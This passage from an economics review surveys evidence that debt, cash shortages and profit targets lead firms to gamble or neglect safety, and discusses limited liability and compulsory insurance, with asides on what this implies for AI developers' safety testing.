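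Dou, Johnson and Wu (2025), in *Evidence on the Importance of Market Competition in Distress Propagation*, found that after local natural disasters, damaged companies and their undamaged competitors both cut their profit margins. Aretz and colleagues excluded companies in the five counties nearest to each damaged one, but a competitor may be much further away. Some of the companies they treated as unaffected may therefore have been reacting to the storm too. It is unclear how this affects their estimates.

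### Speculating with spare cash

A company can also gamble without changing its business. Chen and Duchin (2019), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, recall that Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, once gambled the company's last $5,000 in Las Vegas and won enough to operate for another week. Buying shares or bonds is another way to try for a quick gain, and companies often report such investments as part of their cash holdings. The paper examines what oil and gas companies did with their savings when the price of oil collapsed in 2014.

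Chen and Duchin read the footnotes of annual reports from 122 companies for 2011 to 2016. They counted cash, bank deposits, money-market securities and US Treasury debt as safe, and everything else as risky. Among companies with large short-term liabilities just before the collapse, risky holdings grew by an average of $245 million, or 51 per cent. Risky holdings rose from 21 per cent of the companies' financial assets in 2013 to 33 per cent in 2016.

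The increase was largest at companies whose lenders had the least protection. The risky share rose from 27 to 46 per cent among companies with large short-term liabilities and few physical assets to serve as collateral. It rose from 16 to 21 per cent among those with more collateral, though that increase could have been due to chance. Companies that had not hedged against a fall in the oil price also increased their risky holdings much more than those that had.

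The same companies did not drill more exploratory wells and, if anything, drilled fewer, as Gilje would have predicted. Among companies with large short-term liabilities, those that took more financial risk tended to take less drilling risk, which suggests that some replaced one with the other.

These investments were small compared with the companies' debts and wells. Among companies with large short-term liabilities, they grew from 2.2 to 4.8 per cent of total assets. At 4.8 per cent, a company with $1 billion of assets would hold about $48 million of them, and a 30 per cent gain would bring in only about $14 million. The definition of risky is also broad, since a bond from a very safe company counts the same as a share in a weak one. The published version, *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?* (2024), no longer has "risk-shift" in its title, which seems right because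 buying riskier assets does not by itself show that lenders lost money.

### Lender control, debt maturity and the choice of measure

Lender control explains much of the disagreement. As distress grows, a company is more tempted to gamble, but its lenders also have more power to prevent it. In moderate distress, the lenders often have no right to interfere yet. By the time distress is severe, the company has often broken a covenant and lost some of its freedom. If so, risk should rise with distress and then fall, which is the pattern Aretz and colleagues found.

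It also helps explain Gilje's result. The companies he studied reached an average default probability of 44 per cent, close to that of the distressed group in the hurricane study. His comparison group reached 18 per cent, nearer to moderate distress. If the comparison group explored somewhat more after the price collapse, that increase would account for part of the gap he measured. His estimate is the difference between the two groups, so it doesn't show how much each group changed.

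The bank covenants in Gilje's sample limited things like debt relative to earnings, not exploration, but he suggests that they gave banks indirect influence over it. A company close to breaking a covenant needs its bank's goodwill, and the bank can object to plans the contract doesn't cover.

But lenders in control do not always want safety. *Uncertainty and Zombie Firms* (2025) presents a model in which lenders prop up failing borrowers because they are speculating on a recovery. High uncertainty in a recession encourages this, as do government guarantees on the lenders' own debts. Lender control therefore restrains risk-taking less when lenders expect someone else to cover their losses.

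Gilje found the largest cuts in exploration among companies whose debts were due soon, while Chen and Duchin found the most speculation among companies with large short-term liabilities. The results may differ because some gambles can pay off sooner than others. A company that must repay a loan in six months can't wait for a new oil field to produce, but it can buy shares today and sell them next week. Such purchases also resemble the fair bets in the model by Della Seta and colleagues, where short-term debt makes owners want to speculate. However, Gilje's results and Chen and Duchin's aren't fully comparable, because Chen and Duchin's figure includes bills from suppliers as well as loans.

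How visible a gamble is may matter as much as how quickly it pays off. Oil companies publish their exploration spending every year, so a bank can ask about it. But a company can hold riskier securities as part of its cash, and a lender who looks only at the total will miss them. If an AI developer moved chips and staff from safety testing to training, that would be closer to the securities example.

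Different measures of risk can also give different results for the same company. Gilje found that exploration's share of spending was only weakly related to two common measures, the volatility of profits and of share prices. A company could therefore drill more carefully while nervous investors made its share price more volatile. This is a reason to give less weight to studies that rely on volatility alone.

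Some of the conflict between the studies remains. According to Gilje, the loan contracts in Rauh's pension study did not restrict how companies invested the funds either, and shares are quick to buy and sell. By the reasoning that fits Chen and Duchin's oil companies, distressed companies should have taken more risk with their pension funds, but they took less. Managers may have worried about their own pensions or reputations, or about having to put more money into the fund after a loss. Lender control also predicts that companies free of strict covenants will gamble, but Gilje found only that they cut exploration less than others did.

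The finding that moderately distressed companies take more risk also needs confirming in other settings, because the best evidence for it, the hurricane study, covers only 178 damaged companies in one country. On the evidence so far, an indebted company is most likely to gamble after its finances have weakened but before its lenders can act, and to do so in ways the lenders do not see.

### What finance chiefs say and what managers do

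Finance chiefs give risk-shifting little thought when they decide how to borrow. Gilje reports that in a survey Graham and Harvey published in 2001, it was the least important factor both in choosing how long debts should last and in deciding whether to issue convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. In theory, these bonds should help, because lenders who can share in the gains lose less when owners gamble. A 2007 survey of Dutch finance chiefs gave similar results, according to Aretz and colleagues.

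These answers may mean that risk-shifting is rare, or that it is a real danger but finance chiefs of healthy companies have no reason to think about it. Finance chiefs may also deal with it without using the economists' name for it, for example by accepting covenants because the bank insists. Few people would admit in a survey that they planned to gamble with a lender's money. The questions were also about how companies borrow, so the answers are weak evidence about what a manager would do near default.

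Lenders' behaviour suggests that they take the danger more seriously. Becker and Strömberg found that new bonds from Delaware companies had fewer covenants after the Delaware ruling gave directors a reason to consider lenders' interests. The change was concentrated among companies closer to distress, but this finding is less certain than the overall change, because only 587 of the 4,173 bonds could be matched to an estimate of how close the issuer was to default. Lenders seem to have been using covenants to guard against decisions that the ruling made less likely.

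Hernandez-Lagos, Povel and Sertsios (2017), in *An Experimental Analysis of Risk-Shifting Behavior*, ran a laboratory experiment with senior managers in Santiago, Chile. The researchers could add or remove factors that should, in theory, discourage risk-shifting. The managers shifted risk in the simplest version, but did so less when survival had a continuation value, the experiment's version of franchise value.

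Hernández-Lagos and colleagues also used two versions of the instructions, one of which told the managers that the researchers would reveal their results at the end of the session. Concern for reputation reduced risk-shifting too. When the managers faced both a continuation value and a threat to their reputations, risk-shifting disappeared.

This supports the idea that franchise value and managers' fear for their reputations can outweigh the temptation to gamble, even when no lender is in control. It may also help explain Andrade and Kaplan's results, if the companies they studied had sound businesses worth keeping. A laboratory session cannot reproduce the pressure of a real bankruptcy, and the managers were not risking companies they had built. The experiment is better evidence about which conditions restrain people than about how often those conditions hold in failing companies.

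## Evidence on accidents and product quality

Injuries at work give a more direct test of whether firms short of money neglect safety, because many American employers must log them. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched these logs to the accounts of the firms that owned the workplaces. Injury counts can reveal safety cuts that a budget would not show, because firms rarely track what they spend on safety and some precautions slow or stop production. The aluminium producer Alcoa, for example, limited forklift trucks on one production floor to four miles an hour, and a plant that locks a faulty machine until someone repairs it loses output.

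### Debt and workplace injuries

The study covers 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009, and leaves out financial firms and regulated utilities. The logs include any injury that led to death, unconsciousness, time off, restricted work or treatment beyond first aid. The average workplace had about four such injuries a year per hundred employees.

Simply comparing injury rates at indebted firms with those at other firms would be misleading. Heavy machinery injures people, but it also makes good collateral, so firms that use it can borrow more. Poor managers may both lose money and neglect safety. A fast-growing firm uses up cash and hires inexperienced staff. Injuries also cost money, so they may cause debt rather than result from it.

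To reduce these problems, Cohn and Wardlaw followed the 7,918 workplaces that appeared in the data more than once, and allowed for changes affecting a whole industry or state in a given year. When a firm's debt was higher by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. Injuries that caused at least a day off work were 6.5 per cent more common. An average-sized workplace, with 353 employees, would have about 15 injuries a year, so the increase is less than one injury. But it is larger than existing estimates of how much injuries fall after a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

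Debt in the two previous years predicted injuries, while debt in later years did not. This makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

The results for cash fit the theory less well. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Debt can make a workplace more dangerous because interest payments use up cash or because of debt overhang, and this comparison does not show which explanation is right.

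### Three sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three outside events that increased or reduced some firms' cash. For each event, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injury rates changed in the two groups.

Cohn and Wardlaw studied workplace injuries around three events that changed firms' access to cash. In 2004 Congress let firms bring home foreign profits at a one-off tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent, and they brought home $312 billion. In 2007 credit became hard to get, so firms with large debts falling due had to find the cash elsewhere. Finally, the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. Some oil producers also owned businesses unrelated to oil, and Cohn and Wardlaw looked at injuries in those businesses because the parent firm could move its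 oil money into them.

| Event | Affected firms | Measured change in injuries | Projected for a large change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Had foreign profits | 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Had large debts due within a year | 2.8% more | 11.9% more |
| Oil price, 2002–09 | Also produced oil | 2.2% fewer for each doubling of the price | 8.4% fewer |

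The last column shows the estimated effect of a gain (or, in the credit crisis, a loss) of cash equal to about 15 per cent of a firm's assets. The tax holiday and the credit crisis changed the typical affected firm's cash by less than a third of that. The projections therefore rely on the effect being proportional to the change in cash.

Each test has a weakness. The oil test covers 150 workplaces, but they belong to only 19 firms. In the credit crisis test, the two groups of workplaces differed from the start, and their injury rates were already following different trends. The tax holiday result became less certain in one type of calculation when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry. But a firm's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so hidden differences between firms would have had to produce the expected result three times. Together,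 the tests are therefore more convincing than the comparison of debts. The tax holiday and the oil price also had larger effects at firms with more debt.

Most of these firms were not close to default, so a lack of cash seems able to make workplaces more dangerous long before the owners have any reason to gamble.

### What injuries cost the owners

Dangerous workplaces also seem to be bad for shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms with an injury rate one standard deviation higher were worth about 6 per cent less the following year. They estimate the cost at roughly $100,000 per injury, but warn that this depends on many assumptions. The figure is plausible, because earlier research suggests that employers pay between $50,000 and $300,000 in extra wages for each additional injury that workers expect. Injuries also interrupt production and raise insurance costs.

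Badly run firms may have both high injury rates and low share prices, so the injuries may not explain the whole difference in share prices. But if they explain much of it, firms short of cash were giving up safety measures that would have paid for themselves, as we would expect if they faced a financing constraint.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax) in the previous year. An accident was any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, and the extra dangers of flying abroad or in Alaska.

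Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This is evidence against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both making money and avoiding accidents.

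The link was strongest at the smaller airlines and did not appear at the largest. Rose found a similar pattern in reports of incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, a margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more tightly.

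Profit margins do not show whether an airline had too much debt or too little cash, so Rose could not separate these explanations. Her more direct measures gave confusing results. For example, small airlines with more working capital reported more incidents. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, Dionne and colleagues found some evidence in 1997 that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. This fits the theories about owners near default better than Rose's results do, although few airlines ever owe that much.

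### Late planes, empty shelves and recalls

Airlines lose bags and arrive late far more often than they have accidents, so researchers can measure these failures more precisely. Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, after allowing for the possibility that poor service had caused the distress. They also found that service partly recovered in bankruptcy, which could be because airlines planned further ahead or because they could borrow more easily.

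A study of supermarkets found similar results for debt. Matsa used the records behind the American consumer price index to measure how often products were out of stock. Supermarkets that took on heavy debt ran out of products more often, apparently because they were saving cash to repay lenders.

Product recalls involve hidden faults, which are closer to safety failures. Cohn and Wardlaw report that a 2014 working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam presented evidence that firms with more debt were more likely to recall a product. A firm might recall more products because it makes more defective ones or because it is quicker to admit defects. The second explanation seems less likely for an indebted firm, since a recall costs money immediately.

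### Where more debt went with better safety

Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, reached the opposite conclusion about debt. Plants whose owners had more debt had fewer serious safety violations, especially when profits were low. Plants whose owners had higher profit margins also had fewer serious violations, much as Rose found for airline accidents. The study used 5,492 inspections by the American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or its state counterparts. They covered 793 plants in thirteen industries between 1972 and 1987.

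The result for debt depends on the method. In a simple comparison, firms with more debt had more violations. When Golbe and Filer controlled for lasting differences between plants, firms with more debt had fewer violations. They concluded that indebted firms tended to own plants that were prone to violations for other reasons.

Debt might improve safety if lenders watch a firm closely, or if its managers try harder to avoid an expensive bankruptcy. Golbe and Filer also suggest that an indebted firm might pass more inspections without becoming safer. OSHA's safety standards deal largely with equipment, which lenders like because they can inspect it and sell it. The firm might therefore buy the required machine guards while spending less on training.

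Cohn and Wardlaw make a similar objection to Filer and Golbe's 2003 version, which counted violations instead of injuries. They also object that it did not fully control for differences between workplaces, but this is less convincing. If indebted firms tend to own plants prone to violations, incomplete controls should have made debt look more harmful than it was. The disagreement probably comes more from what each study counted.

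Older studies of other industries also disagree. Golbe and Filer report that railways in financial difficulty had weaker safety records in the 1960s, but that a study of nuclear power plants found no effect of financial strength. Another study found that more profitable airlines spent more on maintenance, but that this spending was not significantly linked to accidents.

Private equity buyouts complicate the idea that debt harms safety. In a typical buyout, an investment firm buys a company largely with borrowed money. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) reports that Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found significant improvements in injury rates after buyouts. They argue that a company that leaves the stock market faces less pressure for short-term results and can concentrate on running its operations better. A buyout also changes the owners and often the managers, so the debt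 itself may still have harmed safety, but the finding shows that other changes can outweigh its effect.

### Safety after lenders gain control

In the hurricane study, lenders' control after a covenant breach seemed to restrain risk-taking. But *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) reports that this control may also make workplaces more dangerous. The 2023 study covered 2,049 American firms whose loans required either a minimum net worth or enough short-term assets to cover short-term debts.

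If a loan requires a net worth of $100 million, a firm with $99 million has broken its terms, which gives the lenders power over it. A firm with $101 million is much the same, except that its lenders have not gained that power. Comparing firms just above and just below the threshold can therefore show the effects of lenders' power.

Chatterjee and colleagues found that firms had 22 per cent more health and safety violations in the year after a breach. The average was about 31 violations a year for every hundred firms, so a breach added about seven. Among firms within 20 per cent of the breach threshold, the increase was 25 per cent. They also estimated that penalties rose by 83 per cent, but this figure is less reliable because most firms probably paid no penalty in a given year, which makes percentage changes hard to interpret.

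Even the narrower comparison is fairly broad. If the minimum were $100 million, it would include firms with net worths of $80 million and $120 million, which may differ in many ways. The study also counts enforcement actions, and inspectors often respond to workers' complaints. Layoffs after a breach might raise the count by prompting more complaints, even if the work was no more dangerous. But injury rates also rose in a separate, smaller set of data, so complaints probably do not explain the whole increase.

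Lenders can make safety worse without asking for it. After a firm breaches its loan terms, they can raise the interest rate or reduce the amount it may borrow. They can also press for lower costs and leave managers to decide what to cut. Chatterjee and colleagues cite research showing that firms cut about 10 per cent of their jobs in the year after a breach, which may overburden the remaining staff. Safety violations rose clearly at firms with high debt or no credit rating, but not at firms with low debt, a credit rating or the most union members.

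This complicates the overhang argument that lenders benefit from safety spending because it protects the firm's assets. A lender hoping to be repaid within months may prefer that the firm save the cash, particularly if employees would bear most of the harm from an accident. Lenders with power over an AI developer might likewise stop a reckless training run but still welcome cuts to the testing team.

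### Pressure to meet profit forecasts

Firms that can easily pay their bills may still be under pressure to cut costs. Analysts forecast the profits of listed firms, and investors often sell shares in a firm that misses the forecast. eBay's share price dropped 22 per cent when the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

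Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The blog The Pump Handle reports that they used data on 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. Injury rates were about 12 per cent higher at the firms that met or just beat their forecasts, where about one in 24 employees was injured, compared with one in 27 at the other firms.

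The firms that missed their forecasts had presumably done worse than those that just met them, and more of them may have been in real financial trouble, yet they had fewer injuries. This suggests that the pressure came from the target itself. At the firms that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut spending on things like training, and where each worker produced more. A late rush of orders could lead to both overtime and a profit close to the forecast, but would not explain the link with spending cuts.

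Madsen found a similar pattern in the accidents of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent its results were above or below it. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

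Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents. The two studies cover different periods, and Madsen's includes many more airlines. A usually profitable airline may also still have a healthy margin in a bad year. Madsen's result nevertheless makes it doubtful that accidents rise steadily as an airline's finances worsen.

Changes in state taxes also suggest that managers cut back on safety to protect reported profits. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in state corporate tax rates. Injuries rose by 6 per cent in the year after an increase, or by 9.4 per cent compared with workplaces just across the state border. The average tax increase was only 0.8 percentage points, so a firm with $100 million of taxable profit in the state would owe an extra $800,000. That would leave few such firms unable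 to afford safety training. The rise in injuries was larger at firms that only just met their profit forecasts.

Tax cuts did not reduce injuries, perhaps because managers cut safety spending to protect profits but do not restore it when taxes fall. That explanation fits poorly with the 2004 tax holiday, when extra cash seems to have made workplaces safer.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found fewer injuries at firms that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong or where injuries raised insurance costs more. The link was also weaker at firms with many government contracts, since governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. Managers seem less likely to sacrifice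 safety for a profit target when injuries would clearly hurt the firm.

An AI developer that lists its shares may face pressure to meet profit targets even if it has plenty of cash. More money would help a developer that cannot afford safety tests, but it might do little for one that shortens them to release a model before the quarter ends.

### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

Most of this evidence concerns common and fairly small harms, and rare disasters are much harder to study. The airlines in Rose's sample had about 980 accidents, of which only about 120 were fatal. If the more profitable and less profitable airlines had each flown half the flights, their accident rates would have to differ by about 13 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation, and their fatal accident rates by about 43 per cent. An effect of 7 per cent, like the one Rose estimated, would be too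 small to detect.

Rose therefore concentrated on fatal and non-fatal accidents together, reasoning that they probably have the same causes. Her estimates for fatal accidents alone were larger but much less certain. Assuming shared causes is reasonable for aircraft, since poor maintenance might lead to either a damaged wing or a crash. It is less clear that an AI model's everyday errors have the same causes as a catastrophe. A developer might reduce embarrassing answers while cutting tests for dangerous abilities.

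Records of minor events can also mislead. In Rose's data, flights abroad had an accident rate about 35 per cent higher than other flights, but only 1 to 5 per cent as many reported incidents as she would have expected. She suspects that airlines failed to report many foreign incidents. A low number of reports may therefore reflect how closely an activity is monitored more than how safe it is.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite a study by Nie and Zhao, which found that deaths in Chinese coal mining rose with mining firms' debts. They also describe the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the largest companies in the world, so financial distress is an unlikely explanation. One explosion cannot show how often such pressure leads to disaster,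 but it shows that the danger is not confined to struggling firms.

The finding most likely to carry over to rare accidents is that managers cut precautions when cash or profits fall short. Like training, supervision and maintenance, an AI developer's safety tests take up staff and time now, and their benefits come late and are hard to measure. The temptation to cut precautions may be stronger when accidents are rare, because managers get less warning. A factory that cuts its training may see more injuries within a year or two, whereas a developer that drops a test may go many years without a disaster.

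The size of the effect cannot be applied to AI developers. If a developer cuts its testing by 10 per cent, the risk of disaster might hardly change, or it might double if the missing test was the only one that would have found the fault. A firm also bears some of the cost of endangering its employees, because they can demand higher pay for dangerous work and their injuries interrupt production, but an AI disaster could harm people outside the firm, who have no wage to bargain over.

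Firms might be more careful about disasters than about ordinary injuries, because a disaster can ruin a valuable business. Regulators may also watch for disasters more closely, which could be why there was no link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines. But regulators can only enforce precautions they know about, and owners have less reason to prevent damage too large for them to pay for.

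## Harm that a firm cannot pay for

A firm with no debts and plenty of cash can still have too little reason to prevent a disaster, because its owners cannot lose more than the firm is worth. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets, and its product has a 2 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage to outsiders in the coming year. A $0.5 billion precaution would cut the chance to 1 per cent.

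The precaution would cost $0.5 billion and reduce the average damage from $2 billion to $1 billion, so it would save society twice what it costs. But the firm can pay for only the first $10 billion of any damage, so the precaution would reduce its own average loss only from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion. The firm declines to spend $0.5 billion to save $0.1 billion. The other $0.9 billion of the benefit would have gone to people the firm could not have compensated.

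### The public in the lenders' place

If a firm with assets of A does damage of H, its owners keep max(A − H, 0). The same formula gives the value of an indebted firm's shares, with debt in place of H. The injured public bears the unpaid loss, as a lender would, but it cannot charge interest, set covenants or step in. The possible victims of an AI model may not know that its developer exists.

Lenders can also pay for a precaution that benefits them, for example by reducing the debt. A similar bargain would help the possible victims here, since they would gain $0.9 billion from the precaution and the firm needs only another $0.4 billion to make it worthwhile. But millions of strangers cannot easily agree to share such a payment, and paying one firm to be careful would encourage others to look dangerous.

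New money solves the problem only if there is a great deal of it. The firm in the example takes the precaution only if it has more than $50 billion to lose, because the precaution costs $500 million, or 1 per cent of that amount. An extra $5 billion from shareholders might rescue a firm that was running out of cash, but it would not change this decision.

A negligence rule can lower that threshold. The calculation assumes strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any damage it causes. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the precaution would free it from all liability. It would then save the full $0.2 billion, and a firm with more than $25 billion would choose the precaution. This works only if a court can tell afterwards which precautions a careful firm would have taken, which is difficult when the technology is new.

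Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that care is cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because if it does, its victims would otherwise have collected the money it spent on care. The discount is small when accidents are rare. If a firm spends $0.5 billion on a precaution and still has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, the discount is only $5 million.

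### A firm worth a trillion dollars

If the firm had $1 trillion in assets, it could pay for all $100 billion of damage. The precaution would save it $1 billion on average, so it would spend the $0.5 billion. But a larger accident could still exceed its assets. The table shows the value, in billions of dollars, of cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point.

| Damage | To everyone | To the owners of a $10 billion firm | To the owners of a $1 trillion firm |
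|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

If the damage were $10 trillion, the richer firm would still buy the $0.5 billion precaution. But it would refuse one that cost $20 billion, even though the benefit to everyone would be five times the cost.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, investors expected its value to top $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims of a disaster the company caused could collect much less than that. A company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and a disaster would destroy many of those profits before any court awarded damages. Customers might leave, and regulators might ban the product.

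The firm's remaining assets might also be hard to sell. Trout notes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or are the skills of their staff. Intangible assets often sell for little after a default. Staff can leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce agreements that forbid it.

Victims would have to share what was left with other creditors. Anthropic has reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Suppliers with unpaid bills rank equally with injured people, although a supplier who could rent the same chips to someone else would probably claim only what it lost. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes $100 billion of damage. Its cash and the remains of its business come to $150 billion, and its suppliers claim $200 billion. Everyone would then collect 50 cents on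 the dollar, so the victims would receive only $50 billion.

But the owners' caution depends on what they would lose, not on what the victims would collect. If the disaster wiped out the company, its owners would lose the whole $1 trillion, so cutting the chance of that by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to them. The fear of losing future profits may restrain a successful developer much more than the fear of being sued.

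Future profits restrain a firm's risk-taking less if a rival's accident could destroy them. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that expects this has less to gain from being careful, because another developer's accident could still damage its business.

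### What polluters did

The best evidence that firms respond to the limit on what they can lose comes from pollution. An abandoned oil well can leak into groundwater, and plugging it costs money when the well no longer earns any. A small producer can sell the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. Texas made this harder by requiring producers to post bonds. Under a bond, a surety company, a kind of insurer, promises to pay the state up to a set sum if the producer does not. It charges the producer a fee that can depend on how risky the producer looks.

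*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used Texas records to study the effect of this requirement. Small producers' environmental results improved substantially, and their output fell. Larger producers with better environmental records took over most of that output, and some expensive production stopped altogether. Shavell's argument predicts these results if small producers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid their costs. Part of the benefit came from a change in who drilled, so the results do not mean that every small producer became more careful.

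A large company can get similar protection by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary cannot pay for its pollution, limited liability usually protects the parent. A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling on when a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution gave some parents more protection than lower courts had, and made little difference to others.

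Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. These subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution control rather than produced more. Because a court changed the rule, not the companies, this is fairly strong evidence that liability itself affects precautions. The effect also varied with the risk of insolvency and with how companies paid their executives, so the problem can arise without financial distress, but distress can make it worse.

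The finding matters for AI developers owned by rich companies. Trout counts Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, among the companies that could easily pay $20 billion in damages. Alphabet's money would help victims only if a court held Alphabet itself liable, and not just a subsidiary with few assets.

*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) reports a result that the simple theory does not predict. It studies companies that had exposed workers to a chemical before scientists identified it as a cause of cancer. Such a company might face ruinous lawsuits years later. Its owners would seem to do best by taking money out early and leaving the sick workers to claim against an empty company.

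Many of the companies, especially those with weak finances, instead bought large, unrelated businesses that produced plenty of cash, which increased the assets from which workers could eventually collect. Shareholders apparently disliked these purchases, since share prices tended to fall when the companies announced them. Gormley and Matsa concluded that managers were mainly protecting themselves, because they could lose their jobs and the value of their own shares in a bankruptcy.

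This supports the earlier point that managers may fear failure more than owners do, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The workers had already breathed in the chemical, and buying another business did not make their workplaces safer. A manager who fears a disaster at an AI developer might pay for more testing, but might also build up cash and other products so that the company could survive a disaster.

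All three studies concern harms that regulators knew about and could measure. They make it plausible that an AI developer would neglect damage it could never pay for, but they cannot show how large the effect would be for a disaster that has never happened.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into a bill that a firm must pay now. Suppose the law required the $10 billion firm to insure the full $100 billion of damage, and the insurer charged the average cost of claims. The premium would be $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so the firm would spend $0.5 billion on the precaution to save $1 billion.

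The firm would not buy this policy unless it had to. Without insurance, it has a 2 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, an average loss of $0.2 billion. The policy would cost it $2 billion and mostly protect other people.

The argument also holds only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise the premium would be the same whether or not the firm took the precaution, and the firm would still refuse to take it. The firm might even take less care to prevent accidents small enough for the policy to cover, because the insurer would pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

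Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that compulsory insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a firm, charge it less for good practice or refuse to cover it, and they can also pay for safety research. Car insurers, for example, jointly funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But insurers have also won customers by setting prices too low, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply only superficially or hide information.

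He thinks insurers can do the most about catastrophes that harm people other than a developer's customers. Customers already punish a developer whose model makes frequent mistakes, but a developer gains little business by reducing a remote danger to bystanders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had similarly argued that companies would spend too little on preventing harm to people who don't buy their products.

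A firm could insure against only part of a very large catastrophe. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital to meet unexpected claims, and they need it for hurricanes and everything else they insure.

In the example, $20 billion of cover would not be enough to get the firm to take the precaution. The firm and its insurer would together have $30 billion at stake, so cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point would save them $0.3 billion on average, less than the $0.5 billion the precaution costs. The same policy would lead a firm with $40 billion of its own to take the precaution, because the firm and its insurer would have $60 billion at stake and would save $0.6 billion on average.

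Trout therefore asked which AI developers could pay $20 billion. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, that several start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI's position was uncertain. He put Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, among the doubtful cases. That judgment is out of date, since Anthropic's cash alone would now cover $20 billion several times over, though the company still could not pay for $1 trillion in damage.

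Trout once thought judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but he changed his mind. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks other problems matter at least as much: the race for customers, the overconfidence of founders, and rivals benefiting from safety research they did not pay for. His guess about Altman and Musk is not evidence, but he reasonably warns that making developers able to pay for disasters may not make them cautious.

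He still favours compulsory insurance, because an insurer could help with those other problems. His preferred law would cover only catastrophic risks and would encourage the major developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. This insurer could fund safety research for all of them without worrying that a competitor might benefit. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned.

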